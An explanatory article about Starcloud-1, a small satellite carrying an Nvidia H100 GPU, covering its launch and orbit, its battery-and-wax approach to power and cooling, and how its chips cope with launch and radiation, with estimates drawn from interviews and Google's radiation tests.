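# Starcloud-1 and the first Nvidia H100 operated in orbit

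## What is Starcloud-1, and how did it reach orbit?

Starcloud-1 is a 60-kilogram test satellite roughly the size of a small refrigerator. It belongs to Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, that plans to build data centers in space. A SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket took Starcloud-1 into orbit on November 2, 2025. The satellite carried an Nvidia H100, a chip normally used in servers on the ground, and according to Starcloud it was the first H100 in space. On December 10, the company announced that it had used the chip to train nanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare, and to run Gemma, one of Google's openly downloadable models.

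Almost all public information about the satellite's computing comes from the company, mainly from interviews with its chief executive, Philip Johnston. The launch and orbit are better documented because journalists, tracking services and amateur radio operators follow them independently.

### Why satellites usually carry weak computers

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels. AI models need similar arithmetic. A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which a computer uses in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce each piece of text. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does this fast enough that AI companies install thousands of them.

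In training, the computer adjusts those numbers. It has the model predict what comes next at each point in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. In inference, which comes afterward, the numbers stay fixed and the computer runs the finished model to get an answer. For a model of a given size, training takes more memory and computation than inference, because the computer has to keep its intermediate results and work backward through them. Model size can matter more than the type of job, though, since a tiny model can be trained on hardware that could not load a large one.

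Starcloud-1 computes in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, where one circuit takes roughly 90 minutes to two hours. Many satellites that photograph the Earth fly there too. Each passes over a given ground station for only minutes at a time, so its operator has to send data to the ground during those passes. According to NVIDIA's product page *Space Computing*, the main reason to put AI on satellites is that sensors in space generate more data than operators can economically send down, so it makes sense to analyze the data in orbit and transmit only the results.

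The computers available for that work have mostly been weak. A small satellite's solar panels often supply at most tens or hundreds of watts for everything on board, and a single H100 can draw several hundred. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry the heat away, as a server on the ground does, so it can permanently lose heat only by emitting infrared light.

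Radiation is another hazard, because fast particles passing through a chip can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or damage the circuit permanently. Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips that withstand this better, but in McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston called them extremely expensive and said they had at least 100 times less computing power than the best terrestrial chips. A middle course is to fly an edge processor, which, unlike an H100, is a small, low-power computer that works where the data originates. NVIDIA lists its Jetson Orin as one of the leading platforms of this kind, and Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from orbit, uses NVIDIA technology to interpret its images on board.

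### From Lumen Orbit to Starcloud

Johnston, a former McKinsey consultant, dates the idea to a weekend trip to Texas to see the site where SpaceX builds Starship, its very large reusable rocket. The trip convinced Johnston that access to space was about to become much cheaper. The first business idea was space-based solar power, in which satellites collect sunlight and beam the energy to the ground. Johnston told McKinsey that most of the energy would be lost on the way down, and that it seemed more efficient to move the data centers that would use the power into space.

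Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company as Lumen Orbit in El Segundo, California, in January 2024 and moved it to Redmond a month later. Feilden had spent a decade designing satellites, specializing in solar arrays and other large structures that unfold in orbit. Oltean had worked on the network team of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and before that had deployed language models on large GPU clusters at Microsoft. In 2024 the company went through Y Combinator, the San Francisco startup accelerator, and the founders published a white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*.

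Starcloud's 2024 pitch on Y Combinator's website, *Data Centers in Space*, proposed training large AI models in orbit, with sunlight around the clock and no need for water, grid connections or building permits. The company planned to launch something larger each year, up to gigawatt scale, starting in May 2025 with a demonstrator "which will train the first LLM [large language model] in space". The Shakespeare run in late 2025 fulfilled that promise. But in a 2026 SpaceNews interview, *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Johnston told Foust that Starcloud would not train models in space "anytime soon", because that would require docking a large structure together, and that its later satellites would do inference.

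In early 2025, after a legal challenge from the telecommunications company Lumen Technologies, Lumen Orbit changed its name to Starcloud. By then it had raised about $34 million, but the satellite seems to have cost much less. According to a company press release on VCAonline, Starcloud designed, built and launched it in 21 months "with just $3 million in pre-seed funding". This is the company's own figure, published to announce a new funding round, and it may leave out donated hardware or salaries paid from later money. Haven Demo, a test craft that the startup Vast launched on the same rocket, cost $10 million according to Vast's chief executive, as reported in ISS Tracker's *SpaceX launches fourth Bandwagon rideshare mission*, a repost of a SpaceNews report. Starcloud's valuation has since risen sharply, reaching $2.3 billion in its latest funding round in August 2026, according to Jewett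 (2026), *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*.

Starcloud belongs to Inception, Nvidia's program for startups. Before the launch, Johnston told Nvidia that the program had provided technical support, access to experts, and GPUs.

The mission tested Starcloud's approach of adapting state-of-the-art commercial chips for space instead of buying the traditional radiation-hardened ones. Johnston told McKinsey that the company has worked this way from the beginning. Ground tests in particle accelerators can show how a commercial chip fails. A flight also tests whether the chip can survive launch, stay cool in a vacuum and keep computing under real radiation, all on a small satellite's power supply. Johnston counts the telemetry on how the GPUs behaved among the mission's main results.

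### Launch and orbit

The satellite flew about half a year later than promised in the 2024 pitch. Some of the delay may have come from the rocket's schedule. Gumush Aerospace, a Turkish company with four very small satellites on the same flight, announced in spring 2025 that they would be in orbit no earlier than June. *SpaceX F9*, a discussion thread among amateur satellite trackers, includes that announcement and SpaceX's timeline for the mission.

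Starcloud-1 launched on SpaceX's Bandwagon-4, a rideshare mission in which many customers split the capacity of one rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Commercial space station demo, data center precursor launch on SpaceX Bandwagon-4 mission* puts liftoff at 1:09:59 a.m. local time (05:09:59 UTC) from pad 40 at Cape Canaveral Space Force Station, with 18 payloads aboard. The rocket first released the main payload, a South Korean military radar satellite. The upper stage then fired its engine twice more, for one second each time, before releasing the other 17.

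SpaceX's timeline scheduled Starcloud-1 to separate from the rocket 1 hour, 13 minutes and 38 seconds after liftoff, second to last on the list. *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in the database of SatNOGS, a network of volunteer ground stations, gives the separation time as 06:22:38 UTC. That is exactly this interval after the scheduled launch minute, so the time was probably calculated from the plan rather than observed. SpaceX had ended its live coverage of earlier Bandwagon flights before the satellites separated, because of the military payloads.

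The same entry also lists the satellite as LUMEN-1, a name taken from the company's original name. Its number in the US tracking catalog is 66303. *Spacecraft information*, another online catalog, adds the international designation 2025-248L but gives the launch date as November 1, one day before the actual launch.

Starcloud-1 circles the Earth in just under 95 minutes, in a nearly circular orbit about 500 kilometers up. The orbit is tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator, so the satellite never passes over ground farther north or south than about 45 degrees of latitude. In late February 2026 *Spacecraft information* showed an altitude of 510 to 516 kilometers, and in early November Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page on a satellite-tracking website, showed 498 to 502. The real descent is smaller than those figures suggest, because the two sites subtract different values for the Earth's radius when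 calculating altitude. A rough calculation from the orbital elements gives a drop of about 8 kilometers over those eight months, which is consistent with drag from the thin upper atmosphere.

Starcloud plans to put its data centers in a different orbit, called a dawn-dusk orbit. This near-polar path follows the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost constant and a satellite can do without large batteries. SpaceX sells rideshares to sun-synchronous orbits, the family that includes the dawn-dusk orbit, under the name Transporter, but its Bandwagon flights go to mid-inclination orbits, according to Via Satellite's *Weekend SpaceX Bandwagon Mission Launches 18 Payloads to Mid-Inclination Orbit* (2025). A satellite in such an orbit at 500 kilometers can spend up to about 36 minutes of each circuit in shadow, based on simple geometry. Starcloud-1 therefore had to manage its power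 in harder conditions than its successors should face, and it could not demonstrate the uninterrupted sunlight that the company's economic case depends on.

None of these launch and catalog records gives a planned lifetime for the satellite. Johnston, answering a question about maintaining data centers in orbit, said about five years was typical for the company's systems, but that is weak evidence of the design lifetime of a first test craft.

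### The satellite and its payload

It is unclear who built the satellite's bus, the body that provides the payload with power, steering and radio. Starcloud said in a press release that it designed and built the whole satellite. But in its 2024 pitch, it described its Redmond workshop as a "payload manufacturing facility", which would fit with a bus from an outside supplier. Goraka's *Starcloud Achieves First Orbital AI Model Training with Nvidia H100 GPU*, a web page without sources, mentions a "Corvus-Micro platform". Astro Digital, a US manufacturer, sells a bus called Corvus Micro. Its news list names several customers for the bus but not Starcloud, although the list stops in June 2025, before the launch. It is plausible that Astro Digital supplied the bus, but nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it.

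Johnston told McKinsey that the satellite runs on roughly one kilowatt and carries five embedded GPUs, but on television he told Bloomberg there were "three from NVIDIA, three from ARM", which makes six. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but some of the chips were apparently not Nvidia's (Arm is a British company better known for the processor designs in most mobile phones). Public accounts identify only two of the GPUs by model: the H100, which Johnston called the most important of the set, and an Nvidia A6000. The A6000, a workstation chip, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*.

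Around the launch, Johnston described the flight as the first attempt to put "an AI data center" into orbit, according to the SpaceNews report that ISS Tracker reposted. In the later McKinsey interview, Johnston conceded that "calling it a data center is a stretch" and preferred to call Starcloud-1 the first satellite with data-center-grade GPUs. The second description is more accurate, because Starcloud-1 has one H100 and a few less powerful processors, whereas a data center on the ground links thousands of such chips.

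### Status in late 2026

A year after launch, Starcloud-1 was still in orbit and had circled Earth about 5,600 times. In early November 2026, Sonik listed it as active, with 54 frames (packets of radio data) received over the previous 30 days, the latest on November 7. SatNOGS had marked it as operational in May.

It is uncertain which satellite sent these signals. Starcloud-1 and Haven Demo were both registered to use 400.5 megahertz. *SpaceX F9* reports two signals at that frequency in the first days after launch, one wide and one narrow, and tentatively attributes the narrow one to Starcloud-1. The later SatNOGS entry lists a transmitter for Starcloud-1 whose data rate fits the wide signal better, but marks it as unconfirmed. Telling the satellites apart should be easier after a year, because satellites from one launch drift apart and the changing frequency of a signal helps show which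 orbit it comes from.

Even a definite identification would prove only that the radio and its power supply work. The H100 could have failed months ago without a listener on the ground noticing. The last public report of the payload in use came during the March 2026 funding round, when The Next Web wrote that the company was processing radar data in orbit for Capella Space, which operates radar satellites. In the interview with Foust, published in May, Johnston listed the satellite's results in the past tense. No published source establishes whether the H100 was still running in late 2026.

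## How was an H100 powered and cooled in a 60-kilogram satellite?

Starcloud-1 could not run its H100 continuously. Its batteries supplied much of the electricity while the computer was working, and a wax-like material packed around the electronics absorbed the heat by melting. Between runs, the solar panels recharged the batteries and the satellite radiated the stored heat into space. Johnston has described this arrangement in interviews but has given few numbers, so the amount of wax and the duty cycle (the share of time the computer can run at its working power) must be estimated.

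A satellite that draws a kilowatt of power also has to store or shed almost a kilowatt of heat. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Johnston said that about 70 percent of Starcloud's engineering time goes to managing heat and the rest to making the chips reliable.

### Stripping down the H100

Johnston said in MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026) that the team had cut 80 percent of the H100's mass by removing the heat sinks, the casing, and parts of the power system such as the AC-to-DC converter. Johnston recorded the interview the day after the December 2025 announcement.

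The heat sink, casing and power converter are not much use in orbit. A heat sink is a block of metal fins that passes heat to moving air, and the satellite has no air. The casing mostly protects the graphics card and guides air through the fins. The converter turns alternating current from the electrical grid into the direct current that chips need, but solar panels and batteries already supply direct current.

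The satellite still needed other converters to lower the voltage. Small satellites often distribute power at around 28 volts, the nominal figure in Umbra's *Power Package* (2026), a data sheet for a solar array and battery system. The core of a modern GPU runs at about one volt. A kilowatt at 28 volts is a current of about 36 amperes, but 350 watts at one volt is 350 amperes, which would waste a lot of energy in a long wire. The final converters therefore have to sit right next to the chip, and because they also produce heat, it makes sense to cool the power system together with the GPU.

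It is unclear what the 80 percent refers to. An H100 does not contain an AC-to-DC converter, which is normally in the server's power supply, so Johnston was probably counting some of the server along with the chip. Without the starting weight, the percentage does not show how many kilograms were saved or how much the flown hardware weighed.

Starcloud has not said which version of the H100 it used either. Its page on the satellite calls the chip only an "Nvidia H100 GPU". According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, the H100 comes as a double-width PCIe card, which plugs into a standard motherboard slot, and as an SXM module, which needs a special board. The card draws up to about 350 watts and the module up to about 700, the figure that 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives for the H100s in one of Meta's training clusters.

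The H100 seems more likely to have been a card than an SXM module, because the card fits an ordinary motherboard, as does the A6000 that flew with it. The satellite's peak draw of about one kilowatt doesn't rule out either version. An H100 card and an A6000 at full power would together use about 650 watts, leaving 350 for the smaller GPUs, the motherboard and the rest of the satellite. An SXM module and an A6000 at full power would use the whole kilowatt, but the software could have limited either chip or run them at different times. Since the A6000 reportedly failed during launch, the satellite may never have drawn its full design power in orbit.

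### Sealing the electronics in wax

The team then submerged the motherboard, the power systems and the GPUs in a phase-change material that "goes from solid to liquid as it heats up", as Johnston told Sequoia Capital. The notes to AI Outcomes' podcast episode *Ep36 First GPU trains & inferences in space!* (December 2025) call it "phase-change wax". Neither source names the product. Paraffin waxes would be an obvious choice because they do not conduct electricity, so they can touch live circuits, and because manufacturers can set the melting point by choosing longer or shorter molecules.

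A solid normally gets warmer as it absorbs heat, but at its melting point the heat goes into breaking up the solid structure, and the temperature stays nearly constant until everything has melted. The energy needed to melt a kilogram is called the latent heat. For paraffin wax it is roughly 200 kilojoules per kilogram, about enough to warm the same wax by 100 degrees.

Data centers on the ground use a related method, immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. According to MIT's *Startup's nuclear-inspired cooling system could make data centers more sustainable*, the most effective form boils the liquid, because vaporizing it draws a lot of energy from the chip. Boiling is harder to use in orbit because bubbles do not rise away from a hot surface in weightlessness, and the vapor needs a pressure-tight container and somewhere to condense. Wax that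 melts and refreezes needs no pump and produces almost no vapor, but it expands by roughly a tenth when it melts, so the container must have room for it.

The main drawback of wax is that it conducts heat badly, about a thousand times worse than aluminum. A layer one centimeter thick with an area of a tenth of a square meter, much larger than the chip, conducts only about 40 watts when one side is 20 degrees hotter than the other. The wax next to an H100 could therefore melt and overheat while the wax farther away was still solid. On the ground, melted wax helps spread the heat because warm liquid rises and cooler liquid takes its place, but this does not happen in orbit.

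Engineers usually solve this by running metal fins, metal foam or graphite through the wax to spread heat throughout it. Starcloud probably did something similar after removing the original heat sinks, though Johnston has not described it. Spreading the heat matters as much as the quantity of wax, since wax that the heat cannot reach in time adds mass without helping to cool the chip.

Summify's *Building the First Data Centers in Space*, a machine-made summary of a Y Combinator interview with Johnston, describes engineers testing components with ice baths and heat guns to imitate the temperature swings of an orbit. According to the summary, Starcloud bought automotive-grade parts, including power converters, instead of space-rated ones, and the mission cost $2 million including launch. A machine-made summary is a weak source for the cost, though $2 million is compatible with the $3 million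 in pre-seed funding that the company cites.

According to the website New Space Economy, solid parts conduct heat from the H100 to large radiator panels that unfold from the satellite. But Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the first satellite has "a very different thermal management system" from Starcloud-2, and that the unfolding radiator belongs to the second. His account is more credible because it comes from the company that built Starcloud-1 and explains why the computer cannot run continuously. The wax only delays the release of heat, so some outer surface of Starcloud-1, possibly its walls, must still act as a radiator.

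### The power budget

Johnston's figure of roughly one kilowatt, which McKinsey reported as the power the satellite runs on, is a peak. In the MCJ interview, Johnston called Starcloud-1 "a one kilowatt peak power" satellite and said it was "running on batteries a lot of the time". A one-kilowatt peak is not unusual for a commercial satellite platform. NASA's survey of small spacecraft, current as of January 2026, lists more than two dozen companies whose largest platforms can reach that level, though many of those platforms are probably much heavier than 60 kilograms.

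The average supply, which determines how much the satellite can compute, is harder to find out. Johnston has not stated it directly, but it can be estimated from his figures for the next satellite. He told MCJ that Starcloud-2 would be a 10-kilowatt satellite with a hundred times the power generation of Starcloud-1. In the later interviews with Sequoia Capital and Foust, the planned power was about 8 kilowatts. If Starcloud-2 can generate 8 to 10 kilowatts, the estimate for Starcloud-1 is 80 to 100 watts.

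This fits what Johnston said about batteries. Starcloud-2 will draw only eight to ten times as much power as Starcloud-1 at its peak, but will generate a hundred times as much. The difference makes sense if Starcloud-2 can run its computers continuously from its panels and Starcloud-1 can run its computers only about a tenth of the time.

Over many orbits, the satellite cannot use more energy than its panels collect. If the average supply is 100 watts and the computer draws 1,000, the computer can run at most 10 percent of the time, or about 9.5 minutes of each 94.6-minute orbit. With an average supply of 80 watts, the limit is 8 percent, or 7.6 minutes.

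Both results are upper limits because they assume that nothing else on the satellite uses power. The radio, flight computer and pointing equipment must also work between runs, and 25 watts is a reasonable guess for their combined consumption on a satellite of this size. If the average supply is S watts, this background consumption is H watts, and the whole satellite draws 1,000 watts during a run, the duty cycle is (S − H)/(1,000 − H). A supply of 80 watts gives 55/975, or 5.6 percent.

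It is also unclear whether "power generation" means the average over an orbit or the output in full sunlight, which is how manufacturers normally rate solar panels. Starcloud-1 spends up to about 36 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. If its panels produce 80 watts in sunlight, the average can be as low as 50 watts.

That shadow time varies as the plane of the orbit turns. The orbital elements that Sonik and SatNOGS listed about 20 days apart in November 2026 show that the plane turns by 5.4 degrees a day. Relative to the Sun, it completes a full turn in about eight weeks. The shadow usually lasts around half an hour or slightly more, but near a solstice it can disappear for a short time. The satellite would then have considerably more energy for computing than in an ordinary week.

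The table gives estimates of how long the satellite could draw its full kilowatt under different assumptions. None of these estimates comes from Starcloud.

| Assumed supply | Average over the orbit | Background use | Duty cycle at 1 kW | Minutes per orbit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 W on average | 100 W | none | 10% | 9.5 |
| 80 W on average | 80 W | none | 8% | 7.6 |
| 80 W on average | 80 W | 25 W | 5.6% | 5.3 |
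| 80 W in sunlight, longest shadow | 50 W | 25 W | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 444 W in sunlight, longest shadow | 275 W | 25 W | 26% | 24 |

The last row is a check on the inference from Johnston's ratio. Blue Canyon Technologies (2025), a US satellite manufacturer, offers solar wings for small spacecraft that produce 222 watts each, or 444 watts for a pair. Umbra's single array produces 120 watts when new. Starcloud could therefore have bought panels that supplied several times 100 watts. But if Starcloud-1 had 444 watts, a hundredfold increase would give Starcloud-2 about 44 kilowatts, far more than the company plans. Either Starcloud-1's panels are small or Johnston's ratio of 100 is very loose.

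Small solar panels would be physically plausible. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, and Johnston told MCJ that ordinary silicon cells convert about 20 percent of it to electricity, while more expensive gallium arsenide cells convert about 30 percent. To generate 100 watts, the satellite would need roughly 0.37 square meters of silicon or 0.25 square meters of gallium arsenide facing the Sun, about the area of one side of a small refrigerator.

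The batteries make up the difference during a run. A kilowatt for 9.5 minutes is about 158 watt-hours, as much as two or three laptop batteries hold. The satellite completes about 15 orbits a day, so one run per orbit would discharge and recharge the batteries about 5,500 times a year. Lithium-ion batteries last longer if they discharge only partly each time. Using no more than 30 percent of the capacity per run would require about 530 watt-hours of batteries, which might weigh three kilograms. These batteries could also support longer, less frequent runs, such as 28 minutes every third orbit, if the cooling system could handle the heat.

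The 10 percent limit applies only to runs at a full kilowatt. The panels limit the energy available, so the satellite can run for longer at lower power. If it ran only an H100 card and drew 450 watts in total, a supply of 100 watts, with 25 for background use, would allow about 17 minutes of running per orbit.

### How a satellite loses heat

A satellite can shed heat into space only by radiating it as infrared light, because a vacuum is an excellent insulator. Johnston compared it to the vacuum in the wall of a thermos flask. People often overlook this and assume that cooling must be easy because space is cold. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, for example, describes orbit as a place where "cooling is inherent".

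How fast a surface loses heat this way depends on its temperature and area, according to the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

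Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud would keep its radiators at about 50°C, or 323 kelvins. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, one square meter of surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 323⁴, or about 556 watts, at that temperature. Radiating a kilowatt takes 1.8 square meters of surface, or a 0.9-square-meter panel that radiates from both sides.

The real area has to be larger, because the radiator also absorbs heat. Johnston pointed out that a satellite receives a lot of infrared light from the Earth even on the night side. At 500 kilometers, a radiator that faces straight down absorbs roughly 185 watts per square meter this way, which leaves about 370 of the 556. In direct sunlight, a coating that absorbs 10 percent of the light takes in another 136 watts per square meter.

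Johnston also told MCJ that a radiator facing the Sun can shed about 80 percent as much heat as one facing away. For that to be true at 50°C, sunlight can add only 111 watts per square meter, so the surface must absorb no more than about 8 percent of the sunlight. The best mirror-like coatings absorb that little when new, but they darken with age.

A hotter radiator can be much smaller because its heat output grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The same square meter radiates about 377 watts at 20°C and 989 at 100°C. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that "a very small increase" in temperature raises the heat loss "by a huge amount". That is an exaggeration at the temperatures in question, since one extra degree at 50°C adds only a little over 1 percent.

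The chips limit how hot the cooling system can run. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an analysis of the engineering and economics, notes that modern GPUs slow down at around 83 to 85°C. Because liquid coolant typically runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, Forethought puts the coolant's highest useful temperature at about 40 to 60°C. A wax for an H100 would have to melt at a similar temperature or lower, with enough margin to allow for its poor conductivity. 50°C is therefore a reasonable figure to use for Starcloud-1, although the actual melting point of its wax is not public.

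A large traditional radiator would have been too heavy. Forethought estimates that the radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so one built to shed a kilowatt at that rate would weigh 77 kilograms, more than the whole of Starcloud-1. Forethought thinks a modern carbon-fiber design could reach about 175 watts per kilogram, which would bring the weight below six kilograms, but nobody has flown one at the scale of a data center. Starcloud avoided developing such a radiator for its first flight by storing the heat and releasing it slowly.

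### How much heat the wax can store

Three kilograms of wax can be enough. Running at a kilowatt for 10 minutes, slightly longer than the most generous of the 80-to-100-watt estimates allows, produces 600 kilojoules of heat (1,000 watts × 600 seconds). Wax absorbs 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts, so three kilograms would absorb all of it. The same heat would warm three kilograms of aluminum by more than 200 degrees, which would destroy the electronics.

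This calculation leaves out the heat the wax absorbs while warming up, if it starts below its melting point. Three kilograms that start at 20°C and melt at 50°C absorb about 180 kilojoules before melting begins, enough for another three minutes. The metal and circuit boards also absorb some heat, and the satellite radiates heat throughout the run.

The actual satellite may well carry more than three kilograms of wax. Three kilograms fills about three and a half liters, and submerging a motherboard and several GPUs would probably take more. Eight kilograms could absorb 1.6 megajoules of heat, or almost 27 minutes' worth at a kilowatt. In that case, the batteries would probably limit a single run before the wax did.

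Once all the wax has melted, further heat warms the liquid. At one kilowatt, three kilograms would warm by about nine degrees per minute. Starting from 50°C, the liquid would pass Forethought's upper limit for useful coolant in a little over a minute, and the H100 would then have to slow down or stop.

The wax has to freeze again before the next full run. Freezing releases the same 600 kilojoules that melting absorbed, and the satellite must radiate that heat away. If it has the remaining 85 minutes of the orbit, it must lose about 118 watts on average. At 50°C, that takes about 0.2 square meters of radiator, not counting heat the radiator absorbs, compared with 1.8 square meters for a full kilowatt. The smaller area could easily fit on the outside of a satellite the size of a small refrigerator.

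Wax also freezes from the cold wall inward. The solid wax conducts heat poorly too, so as the frozen layer thickens, the remaining liquid loses heat more and more slowly. Metal fins help here as well. If the satellite starts its next run while some of the wax is still liquid, the wax can absorb less heat, and the run has to be shorter.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud cannot run this system continuously and that it was "merely just to prove how this works". At a constant kilowatt, even a large supply of wax would melt within the hour, and the satellite's outer surfaces could not remove the heat fast enough to freeze it again. If the panels supply only 80 to 100 watts, the batteries would also run flat, even with perfect cooling.

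All of the computer's energy comes from the solar panels, so its average heat output cannot exceed their average supply. A satellite whose panels supply an average of 100 watts needs enough radiator area for about 100 watts of heat from its electronics, plus the heat it absorbs from outside, even if its computer briefly draws ten times as much power. The batteries supply the electricity for these bursts, and the wax stores the resulting heat so that the radiator can release it steadily.

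### A high peak and a low average

An H100 in orbit can run as fast as one on the ground if it gets full power and stays below the temperature at which it slows down. Over a day, however, it does much less work because it runs only part of the time. A duty cycle of 10 percent gives 2.4 hours of computing at full power per day, and 5.6 percent gives about 80 minutes. At 10 percent, a year in orbit would provide as much computing as the same chip could do in about five weeks in a data center.

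How much of the time the H100 runs affects comparisons with other computers in space. Johnston told Foust that the H100 is "about 100 times more powerful than any GPU that has been in space before", which describes peak performance. If the older processor ran all the time and the H100 ran 10 percent of the time, the H100 would do only ten times as much total work, and at 5 percent only five times as much. Edge processors such as Nvidia's Jetson boards draw at most some tens of watts, so a satellite with a 100-watt supply could keep one running around the clock. But many satellites switch such processors off to save power, so the true gap probably varies a lot between missions.

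Short bursts of computing suit image analysis better than long training jobs. A satellite can collect a radar image, run the model for a few minutes, and then wait for the next image. A powerful GPU helps here because it produces the answer sooner and has enough memory for models that a small processor cannot load. Training can also work in bursts, but a job that takes longer than one run has to save its progress, stop while the satellite recharges and cools, and resume later. The whole job can then take ten or more times as long as the computing alone.

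The H100 may use energy more efficiently below full power. GPUs usually do more work per joule at a somewhat lower power limit, because the last increase in speed takes a disproportionate amount of electricity. But the motherboard and memory use power for as long as the computer is on, so running the GPU too slowly also wastes energy. The best setting for Starcloud-1 would lie between these extremes. Starcloud has not published the power limit it chose or how many hours the H100 ran.

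## How did the chips withstand launch and radiation?

According to Johnston, the H100 survived the launch and by early 2026 had never needed a restart because of a fault in the chip. One of the satellite's other GPUs, the A6000, failed during launch. Johnston also named power delivery and solid-state drives as possible weak points. Starcloud has published little else about failures on Starcloud-1, so most detailed evidence of how such chips behave under radiation comes from other teams, mainly from particle-beam tests on the ground.

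### What radiation does to a chip

Most of the fast particles in low Earth orbit are protons. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in belts. Others come from the Sun or arrive from outside the solar system as cosmic rays, which also include heavier nuclei such as iron.

A particle that crosses a chip leaves a trail of electric charge in the silicon. If enough charge collects at one transistor, the bit stored there flips, as *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) explains. A bit flip does no physical damage and disappears when the computer writes the correct value again, but the computer could use the wrong value before then.

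Error-correcting memory guards against bits flipped by radiation by storing a few check bits with each block of data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which can correct any single flip in the block and detect any two. The H100's main memory has error correction, but its chips are stacked on top of each other, and in stacked memory one particle tends to disturb a cluster of neighboring cells. Several flips in the same block can defeat the correction. Error-correcting memory also cannot correct a number that changes while the processor is calculating with it.

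Latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. The layers of an ordinary chip form unintended switches, which are normally off. A particle can turn one on, and current then flows straight from the power supply to ground until the power is cut. Restarting the software does not help, because the chip still has power. A protective circuit has to detect the surge and cut the supply, ideally within milliseconds, before the heat destroys the chip. Processor cores that run at about one volt are less prone to latch-up than parts that run at higher voltages.

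Radiation also does slow, cumulative damage. Charge gets trapped in a chip's insulating layers, and over months or years the transistors leak more current and switch less reliably. Engineers measure the absorbed dose in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram). Error correction and restarts don't undo this damage. Shielding slows it by stopping the less energetic particles, but the most energetic ones pass through any shielding a small satellite could carry.

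Starlink satellites use some radiation-hardened chips, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out such chips for affordable AI in orbit, partly because they are several manufacturing generations behind. If the chips are ordinary ones, the rest of the system must protect them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends memory protection, current limiting, and watchdog timers, which restart a computer when it stops responding. It also calls for testing each type of device because radiation tolerance varies widely.

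### Starcloud's beam tests

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud tested hardware at particle accelerators, with two rounds using a proton beam in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one using heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Starcloud used the data to choose its shielding and the software that handles bit flips.

Proton and heavy-ion beams test different things. A proton usually flips a bit indirectly, by hitting a nucleus in the silicon that recoils and leaves a dense trail of charge, while a heavy ion leaves such a trail itself. Heavy ions are much scarcer in orbit, but they are better at triggering latch-up and other destructive faults, so a chip that has passed only proton tests could still be vulnerable to those faults.

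Johnston said the team could simulate five years of radiation in 24 hours, about 1,800 times faster than in orbit. This is plausible. Google, which has tested its own AI chips for use in space, expects a well-shielded chip in low Earth orbit to absorb about 750 rads in five years. Delivering that dose in a day takes about half a rad per minute, and the weakest beam in Google's tests delivered about two. But a day in a beam doesn't reproduce the thousands of heating and cooling cycles that fatigue solder joints, or the ordinary aging of the parts.

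Starcloud has not published its results. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a few things had surprised the team, but withheld the details, calling them "core IP". The AI Outcomes notes from December 2025 mention the Brookhaven test without a date or a result, so it is unclear which chips were in the beam, how much radiation they received, and whether any failed.

### Google's results for a similar chip

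Google has published the kind of data that Starcloud has kept private. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiation test of a Trillium TPU, one of Google's data-center chips for AI. The team put the chip and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the TPU ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a working network built like a language model.

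Cumulative radiation damage was a minor problem. The stacked memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads, almost three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else worked correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested. The expected dose of 150 rads a year assumes a sun-synchronous orbit and heavy shielding, equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum.

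Temporary faults were more common. The table converts Google's measurements into estimated yearly rates for a machine that runs all the time, by dividing 150 rads by the average dose per fault.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | Faults per year at 150 rads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silent wrong result from the TPU | 17 rads | 8.8 |
| Memory error beyond correction | 44 rads | 3.4 |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | 0.03 |
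| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 0.33 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.38 |

The TPU would crash about once in 33 years and its host server about once in 17 months, so an AI chip can be very robust and still lose working time because of the ordinary computer next to it. The most frequent faults were errors that give no warning. These came mainly from the TPU's logic and small on-chip memory rather than from the large stacked memory, where error correction catches most bit flips.

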